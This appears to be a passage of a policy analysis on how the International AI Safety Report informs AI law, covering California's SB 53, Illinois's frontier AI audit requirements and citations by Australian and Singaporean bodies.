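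The evidence dilemma, in which governments have to act before they know enough, had the most influence on the policy ideas of Bommasani and colleagues. One answer is to adopt rules that produce evidence, and they used this argument to introduce their proposals for public disclosure by companies, access for independent researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The 2025 edition therefore helped to justify this type of law, but it did not specify the safeguards that such a law might require.

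The working group came closest to using the report as a technical reference when discussing how to measure capabilities. They repeated the 2025 edition's warning that multiple-choice exams written for people may be a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. A regulator could use this judgement about a method to question a company's test results. But the group never cited the edition on how well a technique for reducing risk works.

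For information about companies' practices, Bommasani and colleagues relied on sources other than the report. These included an index of 14 major developers, in which the average score for openness about risk mitigations was 31 per cent, and earlier work that catalogued ways to protect model weights from theft. Their case for independent checks came largely from the history of the tobacco and oil industries. The 2025 edition did cover techniques for reducing risk, but the group did not use that part, most likely because they were writing about disclosure and oversight and did not need to choose between safeguards.

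Even the 2025 edition's account of risks needed supplementing within five months. In the final version of their report, Bommasani and colleagues added new evidence from companies' own documents, including OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

California's reliance on the 2025 edition is also not a fully independent endorsement, because Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji worked on both reports and Bengio reviewed a draft of California's.

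The first page of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a July 2025 hearing, quotes the report's 2025 edition. The committee was responding to critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation. The quoted passage doesn't settle that disagreement. It warns about acting too early as well as too late, so either the bill's supporters or its opponents could have used it.

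### Australia and Singapore

An Australian government web page on the second Key Update repeats two of its findings about risk management. One is that safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. The other is that companies carry out their safety frameworks unevenly and outsiders struggle to verify these commitments.

This government page does repeat the report's assessment of how well safeguards work, but only for safeguards as a group, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between a filter and a change to the training data. The page concludes that the field needs more research and practical solutions.

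The Singapore Consensus instead uses the report as a source of research proposals. A research agenda mainly covers what nobody can do well yet. It can help a regulator identify techniques that are too immature to require, but a company can't rely on it to find the best measure available today. A list of open problems shows where the state of the art ends, but a safeguard's absence from the list doesn't establish that it works.

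### What American state laws name instead

California enacted SB 53 in 2025. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

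The International AI Safety Report is not a standard in this sense, because no standards body issued it and it doesn't lay down specifications for companies to follow. It could only be used as evidence of what the industry agrees on. For example, its finding that adversarial training is nearly universal among leading models is reasonable evidence of a consensus. But a developer could argue that there is little to incorporate, citing the report's remark that best practices are not yet established.

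The term "industry-consensus" also makes the Californian benchmark less demanding than the European one. Suppose published experiments show that a new safeguard is clearly better than the usual ones, but only one company has adopted it. A regulator could argue that the safeguard is already part of the state of the art under the EU's Code, but it would not yet count in California because the industry hasn't agreed on it. The Californian benchmark is closer to the "generally recognised rules of technology" in the Kalkar judgment, and like them it lags behind new research. A survey of research is therefore less useful under SB 53 than a survey of what companies do.

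The duty is also mild. The statute only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" incorporating standards and best practices, although the Governor of California (2025) summarised this as describing how it "has incorporated" them. A developer could presumably comply by saying that it had considered a standard and adopted half of it. The committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), from September, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

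The benchmark was a late addition. In July the committee listed nine things that a company's safety protocol would have to describe. The list included how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments of risks and safeguards, but not standards or best practices. By September the list began with standards and best practices, and the item on reproducibility was gone. Legislators had also removed a second check on companies, a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, to address objections from the bill's opponents.

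SB 53 refers to scientific literature in one place. Each year, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer so that they reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The department could cite the International AI Safety Report under this wording, but the definitions determine which companies the law covers, not which safeguards those companies should use.

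Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final Act, exactly repeats California's wording on standards and best practices. Its section on company frameworks doesn't refer to a survey of techniques. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Act as largely tracking the laws of California and New York, but this doesn't establish whether New York's RAISE Act uses the same benchmark.

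A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as complying with some of its requirements if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. A company in Illinois could then have met a state duty by following a European code that requires the state of the art, and the International AI Safety Report would have been as relevant there as it is in the EU.

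### What an Illinois auditor could take from the report

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

Under the engrossed text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls.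 The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor therefore checks whether the company follows the framework it wrote for itself. The Act largely leaves the company to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will red-team each new model before release. The developer hires a capable team but gives it only two days, and the team finds nothing serious. An auditor who knew the 2026 edition's warnings about red-teaming would not take this as proof that the risk is low. But if the framework never said how long the test would last, the developer has kept its promise. The auditor could describe the test in the audit report and let readers judge. The EU's Code sets a usual minimum of 20 business days, so an official applying it could object that the test was too short.

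The 2026 edition would be more useful for parts of the audit that call for judgement. An auditor assessing internal controls could start from its table of governance methods and ask the company why it had left any out, though the company might have good reasons.

The report could also be used to challenge what companies tell the public. The same section of the Illinois Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If a company claimed that its filters made misuse impossible, an auditor could cite the second Key Update's figure that about half of attacks succeed within ten attempts. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this defence would be harder to make if a widely available report contradicted the claim. The defence could still succeed if the developer had tested its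 own filters and found them much better than those in the report. By 2028, the developer could also fairly object that the figures were years old.

The auditor would have to look elsewhere for a method. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Bengio and colleagues found that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks existed. Commenters on the draft by Bommasani and colleagues also complained that evaluation standards were lacking and that third-party evaluation was immature. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to wait until 2030, two years longer than Illinois has allowed, so that the auditing industry could grow.

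The Act is also somewhat unclear about how deep an audit goes. Access to "materials reasonably necessary" clearly covers documents, such as test records and internal policies. Whether the auditor may also run the model or examine its weights would depend on what a compliance audit needs. If a company promises in its framework that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, the auditor may need to try the filter to check. The test records might be enough if the company promises only to test it.

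Other American proposals would give auditors a more official role. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has passed a law directing officials to study whether a similar scheme would be feasible. A licensing authority would have to define a competent audit. It could also tell auditors to consult surveys such as the International AI Safety Report about the weaknesses of particular tests, which the Illinois Act does not do.

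The Illinois audits may eventually be more useful to Bengio and colleagues than the report is to the auditors. From 2028, the published audits should provide some of the evidence the report lacked on whether companies follow their frameworks, although companies can redact trade secrets and details that affect security.
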